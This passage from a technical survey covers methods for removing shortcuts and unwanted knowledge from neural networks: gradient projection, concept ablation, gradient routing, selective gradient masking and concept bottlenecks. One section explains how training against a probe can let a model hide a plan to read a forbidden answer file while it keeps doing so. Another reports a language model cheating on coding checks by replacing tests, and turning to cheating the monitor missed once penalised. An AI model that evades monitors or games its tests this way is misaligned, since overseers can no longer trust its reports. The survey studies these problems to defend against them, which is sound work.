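Fel and colleagues also applied the penalty to sycophancy, whose source they could not locate in the training data. Language models often become more sycophantic during preference training, in which they learn to favour one of two replies. In the OLMo 3 training data, an automated judge marked less than 1% of the replies as sycophantic, and removing 30,000 suspicious pairs barely helped. In models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, penalising reliance on a sycophancy direction kept sycophancy near its level before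 preference training and preserved most of the training's gains. Several other forms of the penalty failed, so the result depends on details that the researchers can explain only tentatively.

### Keeping updates away from the shortcut

A penalty discourages reliance after it appears. Projection tries to prevent training from building it. Besides editing neurons, Wang and colleagues use their tool-predicting directions to change the gradient $g$ that flows back from the classifier into the rest of the detector:

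$$g' = g - \alpha P g$$

Here $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the shortcut directions. If $g = (1, 3)$, the shortcut lies along the second coordinate and $\alpha = 0.7$, the corrected gradient is $(1, 0.9)$. In the experiments, removing two or three directions worked best, and removing four or more began to take away evidence useful to the detector.

The projection helped more consistently than editing neurons. By a count of the published scores, it improved detection in 29 of 36 combinations of architecture, training category and unseen test category. But it acts only on the gradient passed to earlier layers. The final classifier still receives the full activations, so it can rely on any trace of the forging tool they already contain.

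Concept ablation fine-tuning removes the directions from the activations themselves. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025).

1. Collect candidate directions, either from a sparse autoencoder or from the main ways in which ordinary fine-tuning changes the activations.
2. Read the texts on which each candidate is most active, and mark the unwanted concepts.
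3. Fine-tune the original model on the unchanged data. At the chosen layers, project the marked directions out of every activation: $h' = h - \sum_i (v_i\cdot h)\,v_i$, where the $v_i$ are perpendicular and have length 1.
4. Stop projecting after training, and run the model normally.

Nothing along $v_i$ reaches the output during fine-tuning, so writing more along $v_i$ in earlier layers doesn't lower the loss. Training has to lower it in other ways.

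The main test concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also begins to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Concept ablation reduced the misaligned answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the task it was trained on. It also improved results on two multiple-choice tasks that contained a spurious cue. The researchers had to judge what each direction meant, but they needed no examples of the behaviour they wanted on new inputs. The method can't remove an unwanted concept if no candidate direction matches it. Gradient routing instead sends training updates for an unwanted concept to a chosen part of the network.

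### What a developer has to supply

Labels for the shortcut are often the hardest part to obtain, and the methods differ greatly in how many they need.

| Method | What the developer supplies |
|---|---|
| Linear erasure | Examples labelled for the property, or matched pairs |
| SHIFT | A judgement about each influential feature |
| Neuron pruning | About ten task examples with answers |
| Deepfake neuron editing and gradient projection | The forging tool for every fake in the training data |
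| TraceRouter | Matched prompts with and without the harmful content |
| Group reweighting | A group label for every training example, including some exceptions |
| Last-layer retraining | A small set balanced across groups |
| Attribution penalty | Labelled or paired examples, or a description that a language model can apply to features |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | A judgement about each candidate direction |

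Neuron pruning needs neither labels nor a description of the shortcut. That is convenient, but it is also why the method's success is little evidence of what it removed. SHIFT and concept ablation can work from a description because a sparse autoencoder or another method has already produced candidates that a person can read.

### When the network relearns the shortcut elsewhere

Removing a direction during training does not make the cue less useful. Fel and colleagues analyse the consequence in a small linear model. An encoder turns the input into an activation, a fixed projection $Q$ removes the direction that held the cue $c$, and a readout $w$ makes the prediction. If $\delta$ is the prediction error, the encoder's weights for the cue change at the rate

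$$\dot W_c = -(Qw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta c].$$

The average on the right measures whether the error still depends on the cue, and it is nonzero as long as knowing the cue would improve the prediction. $Qw$ is the part of the readout that the projection leaves intact. So from the first step, training adds the cue back along a direction the readout already uses for legitimate evidence.

In the bird experiment, too, the network moved the background information to a different direction when the researchers kept penalising the original one. Recomputing the direction helped if they did so often enough. With an update every 50 steps, accuracy in the worst group rose from about 85% to 95%.

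Frequent updates created another problem in a small nonlinear network. When Fel and colleagues refitted the projection every 20 or more steps, the cue returned in a linear form each time. Erasing it again also removed legitimate evidence, and accuracy fell to about 50%, below the 65% the network could have reached without the cue. When they refitted every 10 or fewer steps, linear probes found almost nothing, but accuracy stayed at 80%. The network had learned to multiply the cue by other features, much as in the hospital example, and a later layer decoded the cue. These results come from one training run per setting.

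How quickly a large language model relearns the shortcut is an open question. The tenfold reduction from concept ablation shows that relearning need not cancel the benefit within one fine-tuning run. Longer runs give the network more time to relearn, so a developer should test the finished model with the cue changed to check that the projection worked.

### Why training against a detector weakens it

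Monitoring tools have the same problem. Suppose a probe can detect from a model's activations that the model is about to read the answer from a forbidden file. The probe's score is evidence about the model's behaviour as long as the developer only monitors it. If she adds the score to the loss, training can lower it by making the model stop opening the file, or by making the model represent the plan in a form the probe doesn't detect while it keeps opening the file.

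Training against a probe may change the model's representation instead of its behaviour. Suppose the activation is $(p, 0)$, where $p$ is 1 if the model is about to open the file and 0 otherwise. The probe reads the first number, and the model acts on the sum of both. Changing the activation to $(0, p)$ brings the probe's score to zero and leaves every action the same. If opening the file earns reward, this change keeps the reward that the model would lose by giving up the behaviour. After training, a low score no longer shows whether the model has stopped opening the file or only moved the information.

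Recent experiments by Fel and colleagues suggest that training through a probe can reduce the unwanted behaviour but also make that probe much less reliable. They also suggest that a newly fitted probe usually recovers the signal.

Developers can keep a separate detector out of training and use it only for checking. This helps because no gradient pushes the model to evade that detector in particular, but how much a passing result means still depends on how often training removes the behaviour. Suppose training succeeds in half of all runs, and the detector misses 10% of the models that still have the behaviour but never raises a false alarm. A model that passes then has a $0.05/0.55$, or 9%, chance of still having the behaviour. If training succeeds in only 1% of runs, that chance rises to $0.099/0.109$, or 91%.

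The 10% miss rate must also hold for the model after training. A held-out detector that reads nearly the same direction as the training probe may fail along with it, so it should use different data, a different layer or a nonlinear probe. Fitting a new probe after training requires labelled examples of the behaviour, which are scarce when the behaviour is rare or hidden. A developer who keeps adjusting the training until the held-out detector stops raising alarms is indirectly training against that detector too.

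## Confining what is learned to a part that can be removed

A developer can choose where a network will learn an unwanted ability, so that she can remove it without first searching for it. Such a search looks for the direction, neurons or path that carries the unwanted behaviour, and can miss copies elsewhere in the network. Before training, she sets aside some neurons or adds a small module, then controls the updates so that the ability develops there. She deletes that part when training ends, but still has to check that the ability did not also develop elsewhere.

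A detector's output can be used to select which parameters are updated on an example, rather than to add a penalty to the loss. The model then gets no extra reward for evading the detector.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method that most later work builds on. Ordinary training works backwards from the loss to find how each number in the network affects it. Gradient routing multiplies this signal by a mask that depends on the training example:

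$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_u \alpha_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Here $v$ is a number the network computes, the $u$ are the later numbers that use it directly, and $\alpha_{vu}$ is the mask. Training is ordinary if every $\alpha$ is 1, while an $\alpha$ of 0 blocks the training signal along that connection. The mask doesn't change the forward computation, so the whole network makes the prediction but only part of it learns from the result.

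To remove a topic from a language model, Cloud and colleagues used three steps:

1. Add new neurons to selected layers.
2. Train the model from scratch. On chosen words in texts about the topic, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, to zero or even below it. Train normally on everything else.
3. Delete the new neurons, then fine-tune briefly on other texts to repair the damage.

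Routing is mainly useful when labels are incomplete, because with complete labels a developer could simply leave the labelled texts out of the training data. Suppose a model predicts a fact using the sum $r + f$, where $f$ is a weight in the assigned part, $r$ is a weight in the rest of the network, and the correct value is 1. Both weights start at zero. Labelled examples update only $f$, while unlabelled ones update both weights by the same amount, in proportion to the remaining error $1 - r - f$. If half the examples have labels, $f$ grows twice as fast as $r$, and training stops at $f = 2/3$ and $r = 1/3$. Deleting $f$ then leaves a third of the ability. If the developer had filtered out the labelled half instead, training on the unlabelled half would have raised $r$ to 1.

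Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Labelled examples create useful features in the assigned part, and those features also help to predict related unlabelled examples. This reduces the error, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing. In one test, they routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of the model's shared stream. After training, the words most aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

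Researchers compared routing with filtering on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove what the model learned from stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, which made up a fifth of the total. Whenever some of these stories lacked labels, routing removed more of this learning than filtering did, even after the model was retrained on 64 of them. However, routing also made the model worse at the other stories, in proportion to how much data was routed.

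Deleting the part that holds the unwanted knowledge can damage the whole model until it is retrained. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the training updates for 20 words related to virology to assigned neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After 32 steps of fine-tuning on web text and some retraining on two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on virology texts but only 0.03 above it on web text. The increase immediately after deletion mostly reflects general damage to the model, so the evidence of confinement is the difference that remains after retraining.

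### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced that damage with a variant called Selective Gradient Masking. It assigns some attention heads and feed-forward units in every layer to the unwanted topic and treats three classes of training data differently.

| Training data | Forward pass | Backward pass | What learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted topic | Whole network | Set the gradients of all other parameters to zero | Only the assigned part |
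| Unlabelled or uncertain | Whole network | Normal | Everything |
| Confidently labelled as other material | Assigned part set to zero | Normal | Only the rest of the network |

After training, the developer permanently sets the assigned part to zero. Training on the confidently labelled material prepares the rest of the network for this, because it already has to work without that part.

The important change from the 2024 method is where the mask acts. Take a single hidden unit that computes $a = w_1x$ and adds $w_2a$ to the stream, and let $g$ be the rate at which the loss changes with that addition. The backward pass gives

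$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = g\,a, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = g\,w_2\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = g\,w_2\,w_1.$$

Cloud and colleagues masked the gradient at the activation $a$. This prevents the unwanted text from updating $w_1$ but not $w_2$, whose gradient does not pass through $a$. The mask also removes the unit's contribution to $\partial L/\partial x$, which is needed to compute the updates to earlier layers. Selective Gradient Masking instead computes all the gradients normally and then discards those for $w_1$ and $w_2$, so the text updates neither weight and earlier layers still receive the correct gradient.

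#### Removing Spanish

The first test used a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Shilov and colleagues assigned 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward units in each layer to Spanish, and hid the labels of a varying share of the Spanish stories. Whenever any labels were missing, their method removed more Spanish than either filtering or the 2024 version of routing. With 1% of the labels missing, it came close to matching a perfect filter. The resulting model was somewhat worse at English than the filtered model, performing about as well as the filtered model had after 80% of its training.

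They also looked for absorption in the gradients, using a model trained with complete labels. Without any masks, Spanish text mainly updated the assigned part (relative to the size of its parameters), and English text mainly updated the rest. This effect is stronger than in the $r + f$ example, where unlabelled examples updated both weights equally. But the rest of the network received updates of similar size from both languages, so gradient size alone doesn't explain why that part learned so little Spanish.

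#### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The second test used labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so the labels included that classifier's natural errors. The model had 254 million parameters, and its assigned part was again 64 feed-forward units, now out of 4,096, and one attention head out of 32. Shilov and colleagues compared the method with a weak filter, which removed biology articles from the training data, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

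The researchers expressed each loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 38% less training compute.

| Method | Biology (higher means better removal) | Related sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

Shilov and colleagues give the general penalty as 6% in some places and 5% in others. The filtered models have negative penalties because the saved compute was used to train them on more general articles. Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than the strict filter and did less damage to knowledge of related sciences, but it damaged that knowledge far more than the weak filter did. A developer who cares about medicine might reasonably accept the small amount of extra biology knowledge that the weak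 filter leaves in the model.

Confinement is attractive partly because a single training run can produce both a full model and a restricted one. The version in the table does this badly, because the model already had a penalty of 85% on biology before deletion. With looser masking and a larger assigned part, the penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after.

#### How quickly the knowledge returns

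Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each restricted model on a mixture of biology and other articles until its biology loss matched that of an unrestricted model. They included a model that, after training, had been edited with RMU, a common unlearning method that scrambles the activations produced by unwanted text.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
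| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |

Filtering has nearly all of masking's sevenfold advantage over RMU, because both methods keep the knowledge out of the remaining parameters, which makes it slow to relearn. Masking had also made the model slightly worse in general, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models from earlier in training that had a similar general loss. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the masked model recovered the knowledge at the same rate as the model with the weak filter.

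### Parameter leakage and model size

Parameter leakage is knowledge that ends up outside the part assigned to hold it. To measure it, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English stories and varying amounts of Spanish. They then looked up how much Spanish an ordinary model needs to match the Spanish loss of a masked model after deletion. With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the 64-million-parameter model had seen 144 million Spanish tokens without a label, but it performed like an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000:

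$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

Filtering has a leakage of 100% by this definition, because every Spanish token the filter misses trains the model normally. For the largest model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage fell steadily as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters.

That trend is encouraging but covers only an eightfold range of model sizes, all far smaller than frontier models. The assigned part stayed at one head and 64 units, so its share of the network shrank as the network grew. The amount of training data also grew, so the experiment can't separate the effects of network size, the assigned part's share and the amount of data. Spanish is also unusually easy to tell apart from English, whereas hazardous biology shares most of its vocabulary and reasoning with ordinary biology. A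 low leakage rate can still let through a lot of knowledge. If a larger training run contained 10 billion unlabelled tokens on the topic, a leakage of 0.7% would be equivalent to ordinary training on about 70 million of them.

In the largest scaling test so far, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters were trained with a removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting modules closely matched filtering the subjects out of the training data at every size, and removal became more effective as the models grew. One training run could also produce five different restricted models, whereas filtering would have needed five runs. But every text in the scaling test had a correct label. The researchers tested missing labels only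 at 800 million parameters, where they hid half the labels, so it remains unclear how well the method scales when labels are missing. In that test, the model's loss on the removed subjects after deletion equalled that of an ordinary model after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. Deleting modules was clearly better than filtering, but much of the knowledge remained. The researchers also do not know whether later stages of training, such as instruction tuning, would undo the separation.

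### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

All these methods start at or near the beginning of training. A developer who already has a large trained model needs to move the knowledge into a removable part before deleting it. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) do this in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* with a method called REX, which applies to mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many separate feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token.

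1. Count how often the router selects each expert on hazardous texts and on general texts. In every layer, copy the eight experts with the largest difference, and weaken the originals by a fixed factor.
2. Continue training. Hazardous texts update only the copies and general texts only the original experts, while both update the router. On general texts, block the copies completely, so that the original experts learn to manage without them.
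3. Add two terms to the loss that push the router to send hazardous tokens to the copies and keep general tokens away from them.
4. Delete the copies, then apply a light version of RMU to the rest of the model.

The cleanup at the end does much of the work. Jin and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. These are the results for biology on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters:

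| Procedure | Correct answers | After further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| Deletion alone | 62.9% | Not reported |
| Cleanup alone | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| Deletion and cleanup | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| The same, with the copies put back during fine-tuning and deleted again | 32.4% | 42.8% |

After the copies were deleted but before cleanup, the three models in the study still answered 62.9–70.2% of the biology questions correctly, keeping 65–84% of their original above-chance performance. Jin and colleagues attribute this to incomplete forgetting in the original experts and to knowledge in parts they had frozen, such as attention. The copies did hold specific knowledge, since deleting the same number of random experts from one of the models barely changed its score. The study's main result, a drop of 48.4 percentage points from deletion, compares the cleaned model with and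 without the copies. That drop is much larger than the effect of deletion alone because the cleanup had already removed knowledge from the rest of the model.

The benefit of deletion is clearer after fine-tuning. With cleanup alone, fine-tuning restored nearly all the knowledge, although the data contained no life-science material. The best result, 42.8%, depends on fine-tuning with the copies in place, so that they absorb related updates, which are then deleted with them. Only the developer can do this, because someone who downloads the public model has no copies to attach. The 63.0% in the row above is the better guide to what would happen if that person fine-tuned the model.

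### When the unwanted thing is a shortcut

A classifier can recognise Spanish or biology in a text. A shortcut is harder to label, because the same training example may teach both the shortcut and the intended method. Labelling can be easier in reinforcement learning, where a model tries things and learns from a reward, because a single attempt often either uses the shortcut or doesn't.

Cloud and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a small network that moved around a grid of 25 squares. It was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost, but the reward differed between the two only in some episodes. The network's input showed which squares were supervised. When the researchers penalised the network for reaching the ghost on a supervised square, it learned to avoid ghosts on those squares but still go to nearby ghosts on unsupervised ones.

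For routing, the network had a diamond module and a ghost module. When an episode ended on a supervised square, only the matching module learned from it. All other episodes updated the network normally. After training, only the diamond module was used. With 5% supervision, it did about as well as the other methods with six times as much, and it had some success even with 1%. However, the task was very simple, and the method works only if the network still behaves coherently without the deleted module.

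*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the idea to language models that cheat. In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target number. It returned a solution and the test that checked it, and earned full reward if the solution passed that test. The model could therefore cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the rule that it must use each number exactly once, or changing the problem. The monitor detected only the replaced tests.

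Ward and colleagues added two small modules, one of them removable, to the frozen model. They updated only the removable module, at double strength, on attempts that the monitor flagged, and updated both modules on all other attempts. They did not change the reward. With the removable module switched off, they also trained the model on separate programming problems that offered no way to cheat.

| Training | Attempts that cheated |
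|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Reward penalty for flagged attempts | About 26% |
| Two modules without routing, one deleted | About 22% |
| Routing, removable module deleted | 1.6% |

With the penalty, the model stopped replacing tests entirely but deleted the rule instead. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating. With routing, the model replaced tests in up to 38% of attempts during training, and deleting the module eliminated nearly all of these replacements. The share of problems the model solved honestly also rose by at least 16 percentage points.

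This experiment is weaker evidence for absorption than it appears, because there was little undetected cheating for the module to absorb. The other forms of cheating never became common, probably because the model was already earning full reward by replacing tests. The better evidence comes from six toy tasks with a model of 135 million parameters. In one, the model earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" to its answers, and the monitor missed "indeed". In some of these tasks the model used undetected forms of cheating throughout training, and routing still left less cheating than any other method. However, these runs also included a limited amount of reward penalty. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak, and in exploratory runs they did not find the strong separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

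They also tested supervised training on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, using recorded programming sessions. Half the sessions contained cheating, and only a fifth of those had a label. When prompted to cheat, the trained model did so in none of 99 tasks, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Without that prompt, models trained with most methods cheated so rarely that the comparison was inconclusive. Each result came from a single training run.

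Routing can fail in reinforcement learning in ways that a penalty does not. If the model learns to cheat on every attempt, it never practises the real task, and deleting the removable module leaves a model that has learned nothing useful. Ward and colleagues produced this failure in a sorting task, where a reward penalty did slightly better. Useful skills can also end up in the removable module, because every unflagged attempt updates it too.

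#### Shortcuts that share their examples with the intended route

Confining a shortcut to a removable part requires a category of examples that someone can label, but for many shortcuts no set of examples corresponds to the shortcut alone. A classifier learns about both cows and grass from a photograph of a cow on grass, so confining what it learns from that photograph also confines what it learns about cows.

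The two-weight classifier from earlier shows what can go wrong. Its intended feature is $x_1 = y$, and its accidental feature is $x_2 = 3y$ in ordinary examples and $-3y$ in the exceptions. Suppose a developer sends the ordinary examples to a removable part and trains the rest of the network on the exceptions alone. The rest learns weights in the proportion 1 to −3. It gets every exception right, with a score of

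$$c\,y + (-3c)(-3y) = 10\,c\,y,$$

but on ordinary examples its score is $cy - 9cy = -8cy$, and every answer is wrong. The developer has deleted the part that learned the shortcut, and what remains relies on the same cue in reverse.

Removing one shortcut completely doesn't show that the rest of the network is free of others. A chest X-ray model that can no longer use chest drains as a cue may rely on electrode leads instead, and the low rate of cheating in the arithmetic task doesn't show how the model solves the problems when it doesn't cheat. A developer has to test for suspected shortcuts after deleting the removable part, because the rest of the network may behave differently without it.

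## Building networks whose intermediate steps can be checked

An alternative to deleting a shortcut is to restrict the network's design so that people can inspect its intermediate steps. One restriction, the concept bottleneck, makes the network score a list of named findings and base its answer only on those scores. The other sets nearly all of the network's connections to zero so that a person can trace the few that remain.

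### The concept bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its modern form. One network, $g$, turns the input $x$ into a score for each named concept, such as "bone spur". A second, $f$, turns those scores into the answer:

$$x \xrightarrow{\;g\;} \hat c \xrightarrow{\;f\;} \hat y$$

This is the diagnostic form from earlier with the direct path from X-ray to diagnosis removed. The training data must include the true concepts $c$ as well as the correct answer $y$. With $L_C$ for the error in the concepts and $L_Y$ for the error in the answer, there are three ways to train the two networks:

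| Training | What $g$ minimises | What $f$ minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | $L_C(g(x), c)$ | $L_Y(f(c), y)$, using the true concepts |
| Sequential | $L_C(g(x), c)$, before $f$ trains | $L_Y(f(g(x)), y)$, with $g$ frozen |
| Joint | $L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda L_C(g(x), c)$ | The same sum, at the same time |

In joint training, $\lambda$ sets how much weight is given to predicting the concepts correctly. When $\lambda$ is zero, the result is an ordinary network whose middle-layer units are named after concepts but are not trained to predict them.

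A person can correct a concept by overwriting its score and running $f$ again. Suppose a network grades arthritis as $\hat c_{\text{narrow}} + 2\hat c_{\text{spur}}$ and reports 0.2 for a narrowed joint and 0.9 for a bone spur, which gives a grade of 2.0. A radiologist who sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image sets its score to 0, and the grade falls to 0.2. Koh and colleagues simulated this on knee X-rays by replacing the scores of two of the ten concepts with the true values from the dataset's labels. The typical error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3, but the experiment did not test radiologists working with the network.

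Koh and colleagues also tested the design on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. In a third test, each species had its own kind of background during training and a different one during evaluation.

| Network | Knee grade, typical error | Birds misidentified | Birds misidentified on changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
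| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but reduced it by 2 to 7 percentage points on the birds. It also made the network rely less on the background, because many species share a wing colour and so the background predicts wing colour less well than it predicts species. But the networks still misidentified almost half the birds on changed backgrounds. The bottleneck restricts what $f$ can use but not how $g$ predicts each concept, so $g$ can itself rely on a shortcut.

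### How a concept score can carry the answer

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe a network that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, and no concept covers that. Suppose two patients both have high-grade tumours. The network reports 0.9 for "high-grade" if it has picked up signs of spread and 0.8 if it has not. Both scores are correct as statements about the grade. But the next layer can compute

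$$100\,(\hat c - 0.85),$$

which is 5 for the first patient and −5 for the second, and choose the treatment from the sign. A doctor who reads "high-grade" for both patients cannot see why their treatments differ. If she replaces the second patient's 0.8 with the true value, 1, the layer computes 15 and recommends the treatment for cancer that has spread. All she did was confirm what the network had already reported.

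This is concept leakage, where a concept score carries information about the answer beyond the concept it is meant to represent. Joint training encourages leakage when it lowers the total loss. With the usual logistic loss, a score of 0.9 for a concept that is present gives a loss of 0.105, and a score of 0.8 gives 0.223. If half the patients get the lower score, the average concept loss rises by 0.059. But $f$ can then use the difference in scores to pick the right one of two equally likely treatments instead of guessing, which lowers the answer loss by up to 0.693. At $\lambda = 1$, that is almost twelve times the rise in concept loss. A large enough $\lambda$ would make this gap in scores increase the total loss, but the network can use scores of 0.90 and 0.89 instead, where the answer loss can fall by over 120 times as much as the concept loss rises, so no value of $\lambda$ rules out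 leakage as long as $f$ can magnify small differences.

Studies found leakage soon after the design appeared. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) trained networks with a single concept in the bottleneck. The joint network made far fewer errors than a predictor given the concept's true value, which would be impossible if the score contained only information about the concept. The independent and sequential networks did about as well as that predictor.

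The bypass test does not detect leakage if the researcher holds the scores fixed, because the input has no other path to the answer. She has to hold the true concepts fixed and see whether the scores still tell her something about the answer. Makonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, express this as

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c),$$

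where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. If half of all patients with high-grade tumours need each treatment, knowing the grade leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the score as well leaves none, so the leakage is 1 bit.

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage one concept at a time. Their concepts-task leakage score compares how much the predicted and the true concept each reveal about the answer:

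$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

A score of 0 means no leakage, and 1 means that the concept's score determines the answer while its true value gives no information about it. The two measures can disagree. Suppose the answer is "yes" when at least one of two unrelated concepts is present, and each is present half the time. If the score for the first concept encodes the whole answer, its CTL is 0.62, but the first measure is zero because the true values of the two concepts together already determine the answer. A doctor who corrects only the first concept would still get a misleading response, so CTL, the stricter measure, is safer for her purpose.

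Leakage may not show up at all in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained two networks to classify pictures of simple 3D shapes, one with ten times the $\lambda$ of the other. Both got essentially every concept and every answer right. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the network with the higher $\lambda$ stayed accurate, while the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this drop in accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was weakest on images of skin lesions, so a network with a low CTL still needs to be tested with corrected concepts.

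### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to $f$. Then 0.9 and 0.8 both become 1, which removes the code. When Parisini and colleagues combined rounding with independent training, leakage was not significantly different from zero on any dataset.

With rounded scores, the network can no longer make up for missing concepts. After the researchers removed a large share of the concepts, a predictor that received the true values of the rest reached only about 84% accuracy on birds and on skin lesions, compared with nearly 100% for the full sets. About 84% is therefore roughly the best a network with rounded scores could do without the removed concepts. Rounding also does not correct the network's mistakes. If $g$ wrongly predicts "high-grade" mainly when the cancer has spread, those errors contain information about the answer, and an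 $f$ trained on predicted concepts can learn to use it.

A softer version treats each score as a probability, draws random zeros and ones from it, and averages the answers $f$ gives for them. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) attributes this method to Havasi and colleagues (2022). For a single concept, a score of 0.8 gives an average of $0.8 f(1) + 0.2 f(0)$, which still depends on the score. But $f$ can no longer arbitrarily magnify the gap between 0.8 and 0.9 into opposite answers.

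Independent training removes the incentive to leak information, since $g$ trains without the final answers and $f$ trains without predicted scores. On the bird task, its accuracy was 6.5 percentage points lower than an ordinary network's. Part of this drop may occur because $f$ trains on exact zeros and ones but then receives scores like 0.8. If the scores are not rounded, the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 can still change the answer slightly, though $g$ was not trained to pass extra information through that difference.

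Sources disagree about whether sequential training reduces leakage. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) says that it does, because $g$ trains without the answer. Parisini and colleagues say that sequentially trained networks leak about as much as jointly trained ones. They cite *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei and colleagues, 2021), which used small synthetic datasets. Both can be right about the mechanism. Sequential training doesn't reward $g$ for encoding the answer in its scores, but the scores may still vary with the answer, for instance if signs of a high-grade tumour are clearer in patients whose cancer has spread. An $f$ trained on those scores will use that variation. The amount of variation depends on the data, which could explain why Margeloiu and colleagues found so little leakage.

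Adding concepts tends to reduce leakage. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons when the set of concepts was incomplete. Adding concepts takes more labelling but does not lower accuracy. However, leakage in networks with unrounded scores did not fall to zero even when the set was complete and the concepts were weighted heavily. Too simple an $f$ also caused leakage in seven of nine comparisons, because $g$ then performed part of $f$'s computation and stored the result in the scores. A developer who chooses a linear $f$ because people can read its weights may therefore end up with less meaningful concepts.

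Concept embedding models represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number. This makes them more accurate, but a vector can hold far more information beyond the concept itself. On the bird images, removing up to 90% of the concepts left the models' accuracy essentially unchanged, so the remaining vectors must have carried much more information than the concepts they were named after.

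The last remedy is a side path that passes the missing information straight from the input to $f$. It restores accuracy but is a deliberate bypass. Koh and colleagues warned that a person could no longer cleanly correct a concept, because the side path might be using the same concept. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a partial solution that trains the side path against an adversary so that it contains nothing about the named concepts. Corrections should then work better, but the side path can still carry anything else that affects the answer.

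Leakage scores can also miss a bypass. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark of concept bottlenecks, an ordinary bottleneck had a CTL of 0.052, a concept embedding model 0.098 and a probabilistic variant 0.108. Lower scores are meant to indicate less leakage, but a fourth design, ECBM, scored just 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. These values come from one training run per design. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) avoids the problem by treating whatever the bypass carries as another concept representation, so that its contents count as leakage too.

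### Bottlenecks in language models

Most early bottlenecks for text were classifiers with a small set of concepts, often proposed by a language model. *Concept Layers* (2025) instead adds a bottleneck to an existing language model, at any layer, by projecting the activations onto named concepts. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) lets the network learn its own concept dimensions at several layers, so it needs no list of concepts, but people must work out what each dimension means. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a written caption as the intermediate step between an image and its label.

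The largest test so far is Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, first built a system that labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts. They then put a bottleneck between the transformer and the final step that scores each possible word $y$. The score is a plain sum:

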